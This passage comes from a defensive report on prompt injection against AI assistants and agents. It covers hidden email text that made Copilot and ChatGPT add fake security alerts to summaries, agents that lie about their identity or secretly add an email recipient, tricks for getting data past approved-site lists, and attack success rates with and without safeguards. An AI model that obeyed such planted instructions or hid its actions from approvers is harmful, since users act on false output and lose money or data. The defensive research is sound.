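The headline accuracy of 90% to 92% comes mainly from agents naming themselves. Writing alone identified the correct model about half the time or less, though it was among the top three candidates in 54% to 78% of runs. Accuracy ranged from 100% for Grok 4.6 to 79% for Hy3.

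An attacker can undermine the method with a single instruction. Agents told to give a particular false name did so in 92% of runs. The classifier still identified the correct model from the agents' writing 77% of the time, close to the 81% without the instruction. That test was easier than the main one, because it used six models on one type of task and the classifier already had samples of every model, harness and task.

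The researchers propose accepting the model name an agent gives only if they have writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model from the agent's writing. This raised accuracy against lying agents from 8% to 79%. It worked because none of the three false names belonged to a model they had samples from. An agent told to claim the name of a model in their collection would still deceive them. Checking every declared name against the writing would help, although identifications based on writing are often wrong too.

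The researchers built a decoy that identifies an agent's harness from its behaviour, without asking the agent about itself. The decoy shows the agent three false credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide certain formats before the model reads them, so which credential the agent later uses, and whether it is complete, narrows down the possible harnesses. The decoy also delays one answer by 150 seconds to find when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another. The researchers wrote the rules for identifying harnesses in advance, after reading the source code of about twenty of them.

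These rules identified the correct harness in 92% of runs, with rates from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. The percentages imply six errors in about 72 runs. Some errors came from short attacks that produced too little evidence. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran on Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate the model's effect from the harness's.

All these figures assume that the intruder is an AI agent. As described, the writing classifier always picks the most similar known model, so it would assign a model even to text a person typed. Defenders therefore need other evidence that the intruder is an agent before they rely on the classifier's result. A fingerprint also does not identify the people responsible, because many attackers can use the same model and harness, and one attacker can switch between several.

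The researchers have also put a few of these decoys online, and the decoys have recorded real attacks. One came from an agent that the decoy identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The experiments included neither that model nor that harness, so the identification probably relied on what the agent declared about itself. The researchers had no writing samples from the model to check this against.

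## Protecting the person who relies on a deceived assistant

An assistant that only summarises email doesn't make payments, so an action check has nothing to stop, and nothing in its task would lead it to touch a tripwire. If it gives the employee a misleading summary of the invoice email, the harm comes when she acts on that summary.

The assistant reads the email, including the hidden line, and summarizes it in its own words and layout. The employee reads the summary in a panel that looks like part of her email program. The summary may omit signs that might have made her suspicious, such as an unfamiliar sender's address, clumsy wording or a link to an odd domain. Even without hidden text, an accurate summary of a fraudulent email can remove such signs because it tidies up the wording. Hidden text also lets the attacker add a warning to the summary that appears nowhere in the visible email.

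### Permiso's tests of Copilot and ChatGPT

The security company Permiso tried this on Microsoft Copilot. Its *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, compares three ways to summarise an email: the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams.

When the planted instruction was short and obvious, Copilot detected it and refused to write a summary. With longer, more realistic emails, the Summarize button sometimes ignored the instruction and sometimes reproduced fragments of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but in some email programs it followed hidden instructions. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add the attacker's text. Permiso doesn't say how many times it ran each test, so this ranking is only a rough impression. The differences still matter, because an employee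 who gets a refusal in Outlook may try again in Teams.

In one demonstration, the added text was a security alert with a link for "securing" the user's account. In another, Copilot looked up recent Teams messages and put information from them into the attacker's link, so clicking it could have sent that information outside the company.

Permiso reported the problem on 23 January. Microsoft reproduced it within a week and finished distributing a fix on 11 March. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 7.1 out of 10 and says an attack requires some action by the user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation, according to the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2026). CISA made that assessment on 16 March, four days after Permiso published, so it can't rule out later attacks. Permiso doesn't report retesting after the fix.

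Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, describes a similar problem with web pages. The researchers added instructions to a page, opened it in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, followed by a false account alert with a working link. In another version, the alert contained a QR code, which the victim would scan with a phone, where the computer's link checks don't apply. ChatGPT also loaded images from an outside server, which could let an attacker see when someone had summarised the page and from which IP address.

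OpenAI first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem. It later closed a more detailed report as a duplicate, meaning somebody else had already reported the issue. Permiso's timeline ends on 29 May without mentioning a fix.

Permiso's tests showed what the two products displayed, but they had no participants, so they didn't measure whether anyone believed it. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Permiso's Andi Ahmeti giving his own judgement that the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant.

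Developers can make such summaries less dangerous without knowing how persuasive they are. An assistant could label links that come from the page, show their full addresses as plain text, and block outside images. These changes make a fraudulent link harder to follow, but they don't correct false statements in the summary.

### Whether people notice that an agent has been deceived

Researchers could test whether an assistant makes a false claim more believable by showing one group a fake security alert in an email and another group the same alert in an assistant's summary, then comparing how many people click. Neither Permiso nor the largest of the user studies described here made this comparison, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

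*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an agent is misleading them. The researchers gave 303 people three tasks each from a set of nine, such as choosing a job candidate, replying to email or booking travel. In every task, an attack had compromised the agent. For instance, one CV contained a hidden instruction that changed the agent's ranking of candidates.

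Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Described the attack correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| An alert that interrupted the task when output looked suspicious | 25.0% | 17.2% |

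Even with the interrupting alert, three-quarters of participants noticed nothing wrong. The alert helped most where checking was easy. In the web-search task, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the initial notice to 50% with the alert, but in the email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign that the product was carefully made.

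The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper's text lists group sizes of 101, 103 and 99, while its results tables list 183, 60 and 60, and only the second set fits the reported overall average of 14.1%. Li and colleagues also don't describe a group that worked with an honest agent, so it's unclear how many people would have reported something unusual anyway, especially after seeing an alert to be suspicious. A company would also need a detector to trigger the alert, and the detector would raise some false alarms.

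Studies of agents' ordinary mistakes suggest that effort and information alone don't solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the record an agent shows of its steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

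### What an approval screen should show

If people seldom spot a deceived agent by watching it work, the approval step has to give them the facts they need to decide whether to approve a particular action. It can't do that if the agent writes the description of the action, because the attacker may have influenced the agent.

Under European payment rules, when a customer approves a remote payment, the bank must show the amount and the payee, and the approval code stops working if either changes. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same principle to agents. Their software, which runs outside the agent's reach, intercepts and stores the command that the agent tries to run. It builds the approval screen from that command and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. After approval, it runs only the stored version. These safeguards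 matter because an attacker who controls an agent can interfere with what the screen shows, what the person approves or what runs afterwards. In four of the eight cases where the researchers could measure it in existing agent software, someone could change the action after approval.

In one test, an agent asked to email a report to the user's boss secretly added an outside recipient. The 15 language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, which omitted the second recipient, and all refused it when they saw the screen built from the command. The new screen raised the share of attacks the models caught across the experiment from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials.

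The experiment involved no people, and a tired employee may read less carefully than a model. It does show that the approver needs the right facts, since the models couldn't object to a recipient they had never seen.

Even an accurate screen may not reveal the invoice fraud. The payment really would go to the account number displayed, and the employee is unlikely to know that it's the wrong one. So the screen should also show the account the company paid last time, taken from records that the agent can't edit. These two screens are illustrative:

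| | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Complete the urgent supplier payment?" | Pay an invoice to an account this company has never paid |
| Recipient | Northfield Paper | Northfield Paper, account 5512 9038. All earlier payments went to 5512 4471 |
| Amount | Not shown | $8,400 |
| Source of the account number | "Updated details received" | An email from outside the company, received today at 9:14. Link to the original |
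| Agent's explanation | Forms the whole message | In a separate box, marked as possibly false |
| Choices | Approve or cancel | Hold for checking, or reject. Approval becomes available after a colleague records a call to the supplier |

Software that tracks where data came from, as FIDES does with labels, would fill in the line for the account number's source more reliably than the agent would. The screen designed by Kodathala and colleagues relies on the agent to fill in a similar field, for where a request came from, and marks the entry as unverified.

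The screen may not need to be on a separate phone. In the researchers' experiments, a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same computer. That result holds only if the computer is secure, because an attacker who controls it could alter the confirmation.

### Checking bank details through a separate channel

The better screen shows the employee that the account is new, and she then has to find out whether it belongs to the supplier. Asking her assistant doesn't help if the assistant will search the same inbox.

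Kodathala and colleagues describe an example from a red-team study, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Two agents correctly distrusted a manipulative message, but then tried to verify their owner's identity by asking the owner's Discord account, which might itself have been compromised. Replying to the invoice email to ask whether the new bank details are genuine would be the same mistake.

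The employee should instead call the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived, for example from the signed contract. She shouldn't use a number from the email, the invoice or the assistant's summary, since the attacker could have supplied all three. An incoming call from someone who claims to be the supplier doesn't confirm the change either. She should ask the supplier to read out its account number instead of reading the new one aloud, because a person in a hurry at the supplier might just agree. Until she has an answer, the software should hold the payment and leave the old account number in the records.

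None of these experiments tested such calls, so the case for them rests on reasoning. To defeat this check, the attacker would have to control the supplier's phone line, have an accomplice at the supplier, or have already changed the stored phone number. The last possibility is a reason to protect contact details as carefully as bank details. The call works equally well whether the attacker deceived the assistant, the employee or both, and nobody has to notice any hidden text.

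### How often an agent should ask

Human approval stops some unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The study had no attacker, but seven of the 18 actions the agent proposed, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond its instructions. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

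They also approved the other 40%, even though the screen described each action in plain language. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome $12 travel insurance that she hadn't requested. But people can also approve an attacker's request if it looks like a helpful extra step.

Tang and colleagues found similar benefits and drawbacks when people supervised OpenAI's Operator on deceptive websites. They report that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but their table shows better results in 10, no change in 4 and worse results in 2. People often avoided a trick by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. But they were slightly less aware of the tricks than when they worked alone, because they looked mainly at what the agent had selected.

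Frequent approval requests can lead people to stop reading them or to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval didn't explain what the command would do. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip an agent's explanations because reading them takes too long.

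An attacker can exploit this fatigue by making the agent ask repeatedly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending a person too many decisions can reduce safety. Kodathala and colleagues designed a system that limits repeated requests, but in their simulations such requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The simulated approver was a program, so these rates may not apply to people. None of the seven existing systems that the researchers could test limited repeated requests within a single run. A sensible minimum would be to merge duplicate requests, cap the number pending and block an agent that keeps asking after several refusals.

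*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reserving previews and confirmations for high-impact actions, while a log may be enough for low-risk browsing. Suppose an accounts department pays 300 invoices a month, three of which have new bank details. If an employee has to confirm every payment and each confirmation takes two minutes, she spends 10 hours a month approving mostly routine payments. If the software requests confirmation only when the account number is new, she gets three requests and can spend ten minutes on each, including a phone call. The software has to check for new account numbers itself, because a deceived agent may not report the change.

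Fewer requests save time, but they don't guarantee better decisions. In a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant. Participants in this group approved 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than those who decided on every action. Members of a third group set their own rules in advance and mostly chose to have the agent ask. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after months of requests.

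The second group's results also suggest when a person may be the wrong safeguard. The model sent the participants all seven excessive actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. If the software had blocked all ten instead, it would have stopped every excessive action, but also those three necessary ones. Blocking necessary actions that often would be too disruptive for a travel assistant, but it may be acceptable for payments to new accounts if the block lasts only until somebody has called the supplier.

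Asking people to approve a whole plan may help earlier. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of supervision with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-review strategies, but people weren't correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were under way. For the invoice, a plan to "pay suppliers using existing bank details" would give the software a limit to enforce before any payment request appears.

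### Training for text that staff can't see

Phishing training usually teaches people to look for suspicious details in a message. It can't teach the employee to see white text on a white background, and the assistant's summary may leave out the clues that were visible. Training can still change what she does with the summary.

Underhill recommends teaching staff to treat AI summaries as interpretations rather than authoritative system messages. The employee should open the original email before she acts on anything that involves money, passwords or confidential files. If the summary contains a security alert and the email doesn't, the mismatch is a warning sign, and she should report it. To check a supposed account problem, she should go to the service's website herself rather than use a link or QR code from the summary.

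Comparing the two helps less with the invoice email, because both contain the request to change accounts. The only mismatch is the assistant's claim of urgency, which she could easily overlook. For payments, the rule should therefore be to call the supplier about every new account number, even when nothing looks suspicious.

Li and colleagues propose letting people experience simulated attacks safely. Among participants with the two stronger warnings who noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. This excludes the majority who noticed nothing, and the researchers didn't test later whether anyone was more careful. A company could run a more informative exercise by placing a harmless false payment notice in a test assistant's summary and counting how many employees call the supplier before approving the change. Repeating it a few months later would show whether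 the habit had lasted.

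## Combining the layers and testing them together

A layered defence combines different safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Their order matters, and so does what each one passes to the next. For instance, phoning the supplier protects the invoice payment only if the software holds the money until the employee has made the call.

### From arrival to recovery

| Stage | What happens | What the next stage receives |
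|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The mail system checks the sender and links | The message and the results of those checks |
| Comparison | Software compares the visible text with the raw text | The visible text and a record of anything hidden |
| Classification | A detector scores the text | The text, its score and an "untrusted" label |
| Planning | The agent chooses an action within its permissions | The proposed action and the source of each detail |
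| Action check | Software compares the action with the user's request | Permission, a refusal or a question for a person |
| Approval | A person checks the facts through a separate channel | A decision and a record of who made it |
| Response | The security team stops the attack and reverses its effects | New rules and test cases for the earlier stages |

Tripwires and logs run alongside all seven stages. The early stages can stop a lot of ordinary phishing. Microsoft reported that in the campaign that used invisible characters, layers that didn't depend on them flagged over 99% of the messages.

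Each stage should pass on its evidence as well as its verdict. A slightly suspicious score or a new account number may not justify blocking an email on its own, but the two together are a good reason to hold a payment. If the classifier reports only "safe", the action check can't combine the score with the new account number.

Deleting everything suspicious can leave an agent without data it needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags. Under one kind of attack, the agent PromptGuard protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, because it had lost necessary data. A company can instead keep a suspicious email and restrict what the agent may do after reading it.

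### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Permission limits work even if nobody detects the attack. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, an outside sender may submit an invoice but not edit the company's supplier records, so an agent that has read the sender's email shouldn't be able to edit them either.

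The company can enforce this by giving the agent its own account instead of the employee's login. That account might let the agent read one invoice mailbox and draft payments to existing suppliers, up to a fixed amount. Microsoft applied similar limits in the 2025 preview of its Edge agent, which couldn't use saved passwords, download files or change a site's permissions.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* shows what can happen without such limits. The security company's researchers attacked several browsers whose agents reused the user's logged-in sessions, so a hostile page could make the agent fetch private data from another site. They recommend running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This protects the user's accounts, but the user must log in again before the agent can use them. They also suggest a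 narrow tool for each service, but this could require dozens of tools and would make the agent less able to use uncommon services.

Trail of Bits' longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. The software would list every site and file whose content the agent has read in a conversation. The agent could contact any site if the list was empty, only the listed site if there was one, and no site if there were several, because nobody could tell which source had influenced it. Applied strictly, this would stop an accounts agent from using the accounting site after reading an emailed invoice. Trail of Bits says the idea needs more research.

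A list of approved sites is a weaker substitute, because the researchers got data past such lists by making the agent look up made-up addresses under an approved domain. The lookup itself carried the data out.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is designed to keep untrusted data from controlling the agent. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, which ordinary software runs. As in FIDES, a second model without tools extracts values from the emails, and the software tracks where each value came from. FIDES lets its main model keep planning as results arrive, but CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent opens an email, so the email's text can't add a step.

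Like FIDES, CaMeL still needs a policy requiring the account number to come from the supplier records, and it handles vague requests poorly.

### The invoice email gets past two layers

Suppose the employee asks her agent to pay the morning's invoices, and the attacker sent one of them. The email came from a domain that the attacker owns and has configured correctly, so it passes the sender checks.

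This time the attacker writes the line meant for the assistant in very faint grey. The employee doesn't notice it, but the text-recognition software can read it, so the comparison finds no difference between the two views. The line is phrased like a routine accounting note, and the classifier scores it just below the alarm threshold. Both inspections miss the line, and the assistant reads it.

The agent tries to save the new account number in the supplier records. It doesn't have permission to change them, so the accounting system blocks and logs the attempt. The blocked attempt also raises an alarm, because no normal task requires that change. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls, since they can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

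The agent then drafts a payment to the account number in the email. The action check finds that the number differs from the one on record and holds the payment. The employee sees both numbers on the approval screen and phones the supplier, which says it hasn't changed banks. If the supplier had, a colleague could have entered the new number and released the payment.

One wrong permission could have defeated several of these layers at once. If the agent had been able to edit the supplier records, the attacker's number would have become the trusted one. The action check would then have found a match, and the approval screen would have shown nothing unusual if it used the same records. A separate history of past payments that the agent couldn't edit would still have shown that the company had never paid this account.

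### Responding to the alarm

The security team should first suspend the agent's account and hold any payments it has drafted. Closing the conversation isn't enough, because the agent may have saved the attacker's text in its memory and could read it again during another task. The team should also save the original email, the agent's prompts and its tool calls before anyone deletes them.

Next, the team has to find out how far the attack went. It can search other mailboxes for the same sender, link or account number, and list everything the agent did after reading the email. If someone has tried to use a decoy password planted in the mailbox, the team should assume the attacker has the real passwords too, and change them.

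To recover, the team restores any altered supplier records from a copy made before the email arrived and removes the attacker's text from the agent's memory. If the company has sent money, it should call its bank immediately. The team should also tell everyone who received the assistant's summary that the claim of urgency was false, since they may still act on it. The team should warn the supplier too, because the attacker may have learned about the invoice from the supplier's mailbox.

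Blocking the attacker's site protects other people, though with some delay. Microsoft says its SmartScreen service can block a confirmed scam site for all Edge users within minutes, and that it can within hours update the list of sites its agent may not read. Finally, the team should add the email to its test set and run it through every layer, including the two that missed it.

### Three detectors with the same weakness

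Detectors that read the same text tend to miss the same attacks, so combining them helps less than it would if their misses were independent. With independent misses, three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would all miss the same attack only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Let m be the share of attacks that each detector misses, and c the share that evades all of them because of a common weakness. If their other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

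c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))³.

With m = 10% and c = 5%, this comes to 5.01%. The common weakness accounts for nearly all of it.

| Defence | Attacks missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 |
| Three independent detectors | 10 |
| Three detectors with a common 5% weakness | 501 |
| Four detectors with the same weakness | 500 |
| Three with that weakness, plus an independent check that misses 10% | 50 |

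The fourth detector adds almost no protection, while a check that fails for different reasons stops nine-tenths of the remaining attacks. Rules, a trained classifier and a language model acting as judge could all pass the invoice email if the hidden line were removed, but the phone call to the supplier doesn't depend on the email's wording.

Extra detectors also add false alarms. If three detectors each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless emails, independently of one another, and any of them can hold a message, together they hold about 1.5% of harmless emails. For the company with 10,000 emails a week, that means about 150 harmless emails held instead of 50.

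An attack can also use a route that none of the layers monitors. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could forge a user's click to start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. A detector that inspects only the content of web pages and emails would miss the forged click, because it comes from the other extension.

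### How four developers combine their safeguards

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* follows an agent through a task much like the accounts department's. A user asks why last month's electricity bill was $389, and Gemini looks through old emails and the utility company's website. The agent works inside an isolated virtual machine. Classifiers scan each email and page before the planning model receives it, and further checks look for injections as the model reads. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which addresses it can open, in case an injection gets through.

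When Gemini writes a script to analyse the bills, a component called Policy Guardian inspects the script before it runs. A quick set of rules approves routine commands, and a language model compares doubtful ones with the user's request. Another component checks actions on outside websites and asks the user to confirm any with a serious effect, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site. At a sign-in page, Gemini hands control of the browser to the user. Google says its own red teams tested the whole system, but it doesn't publish the red teams' success rates.

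Microsoft's Edge preview started with a list of approved sites and ran a detector called Prompt Shields on their content. A second model checked whether the agent had drifted from its task. Two other methods were still in testing, one for marking untrusted text and one for detecting drift in the model's activations. This description dates from October 2025, so the product may have changed.

OpenAI has concentrated on training the model and controlling what data the agent sends out. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI gave its Atlas browser agent a model trained against newly discovered attacks. Blockchain News describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for private data that an agent is about to send to a third party. It either blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation.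 This could stop a theft of files, but not a payment to the wrong account, which sends out no private data.

In some products, Anthropic combines its probes on tool outputs with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, which it calls "auto mode". Anthropic says the two layers "fail independently" because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. Placing them at different points should help, but it doesn't make their failures statistically independent. A fake invoice that looks normal and leads to a normal-looking payment could pass both. To test the claim, Anthropic would need to publish how often each layer misses an attack and how often both miss the same one.

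### Success rates with and without safeguards

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results with the safeguards on and off. These figures are for the model with extended thinking on. They come from three different tests, so a lower number in one row doesn't mean the agent is safer at that kind of work.

| Task | Attacker | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
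| Coding | Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, tuned on earlier models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | Probes: 0.18%, 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer | Shade, tuned on the test scenarios | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | Probes: 0.25%, 1 scenario |
| Browsing | Professional red-teamers' attacks, in Anthropic's own test | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | Auto mode: 0%, no scenarios |

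Anthropic ran all three tests and describes the attacks as adaptive. But the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so it might do better after practising on Opus 5 itself. On the other hand, Shade had 200 attempts at scenarios it already knew. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent and risk detection with each attempt.

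The success rate per attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. In the coding test without safeguards, only about 1 attempt in 180 succeeded, but the attacker eventually broke a third of the scenarios.

The browsing test found no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which is encouraging, but the same attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. New attacks could succeed more often. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code also found no successful attacks, and that an outside researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

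Earlier results show that the quality of the safeguards matters. In an Anthropic browser test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The old safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and the improved ones to 1.4%. Safeguards helped less when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that by the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

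Anthropic also compared companies' models on a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a public competition. It built the set with Gray Swan, the UK and US governments' AI institutes and other developers. Opus 5 obeyed 0.2% of single attempts, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

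In OpenAI's own tests of Sol, indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. That is close to the 3.1% in Anthropic's comparison, but the two tests used different attacks and scenarios, so neither result confirms the other. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system's rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated those with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses. OpenAI claims that the newer GPT-6 Astra is much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules, but that is little evidence of how well it resists hostile email.

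None of these injection tests covers an invoice that contains only a false account number.

### Detection first or design first

Security specialists disagree about how far to rely on these falling rates. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. He wants developers to rely more on ordinary code that limits what an agent can do, and says that a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk perhaps shouldn't use a language model for the job. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

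Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and points to improvement from one model to the next. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) accepts that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case" but argues that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI thinks some attacks on AI browsers are probably here to stay, according to Fortune (2025).

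The two camps agree that some attacks will get through, but they disagree over whether a company can safely give an agent more power as attacks on it succeed less often in tests. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 100,000 companies whose agents each have a 0.2% chance of obeying it. About 200 agents would obey. The attacker then has 200 chances to steal a payment if those agents can change supplier records, but if they can't, their requests to do so are refused.

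However, strict limits also block useful work. An outside sender has no right to make the company pay anything, so under the privilege rule that David C recommends, an agent that has read an emailed invoice couldn't pay it, even though many companies want an agent for that job. Limits also do little about misleading summaries, so detection and better-trained models are more useful there.

The argument for limits is stronger for payments, passwords and supplier records, because one successful attack can do more harm than many interrupted tasks and may be impossible to reverse. A low attack success rate is a good reason to let an agent read more email, but a poor reason to remove the phone call before a payment to a new account.

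### A test of the whole system

The company should test the complete system on copies of its mailbox and accounting software, with no real money.

| Part of the test | What to run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Hidden instructions, visible instructions and plain lies | Success by attempt, scenario and technique, and which layers missed each attack |
| Harmless work | Ordinary invoices, genuine changes of bank, newsletters with hidden layout text | Tasks completed, delayed and wrongly blocked |
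| Both targets | The same email given to the agent, to staff, and to staff with the assistant's summary | Whether the agent, the person, both or neither did what the attacker wanted |
| Cost | A typical week's mail, with and without the safeguards | Computing costs, minutes of review and payment delays |

The attacks should vary in technique, because thousands of rewordings of one attack can amount to a single test. Help Net Security describes an experiment with two automated attack tools on the small model Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The test was small, but the larger collection produced the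 weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks.

Every test attack should go through every layer, even if the first one catches it. Otherwise the company can't see how the later layers would have handled it or measure which weaknesses the layers share. The testers should then let an attacker who knows the defences revise the failed attacks, with a fixed limit such as 200 attempts per scenario. They also need to switch off one layer at a time. If switching off a detector changes neither the number of successful attacks nor the number that reach a person, the detector may not be worth its false alarms.

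As in tests of a single agent, the harmless tasks need to include suppliers who really have changed banks. The same researchers showed that an agent can become more resistant to attacks without completing fewer clean tasks. After they retrained Qwen3-4B to check whether each action serves the user's request, it completed 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86%. Attackers who revised their injections about 250 times still succeeded at up to 10% of the 40 weak spots, on the three models tested this way.

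To test staff, the company can randomly assign employees to get the email with or without the assistant's summary, then compare how many in each group call the supplier. Staff should know that the company runs such exercises, but not when.

Some layers can take much more staff time than others. Reviewing the 150 false alarms a week from three detectors would take about five hours, at two minutes each. Phoning suppliers about three new account numbers a month takes about half an hour. The company should decide before the test how many false alarms and delayed payments it will accept, so that it doesn't adjust the limits to suit the results.

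A team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or even a setting. In Anthropic's coding test, turning off extended thinking raised the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% of attempts, but made little difference for Opus 5.
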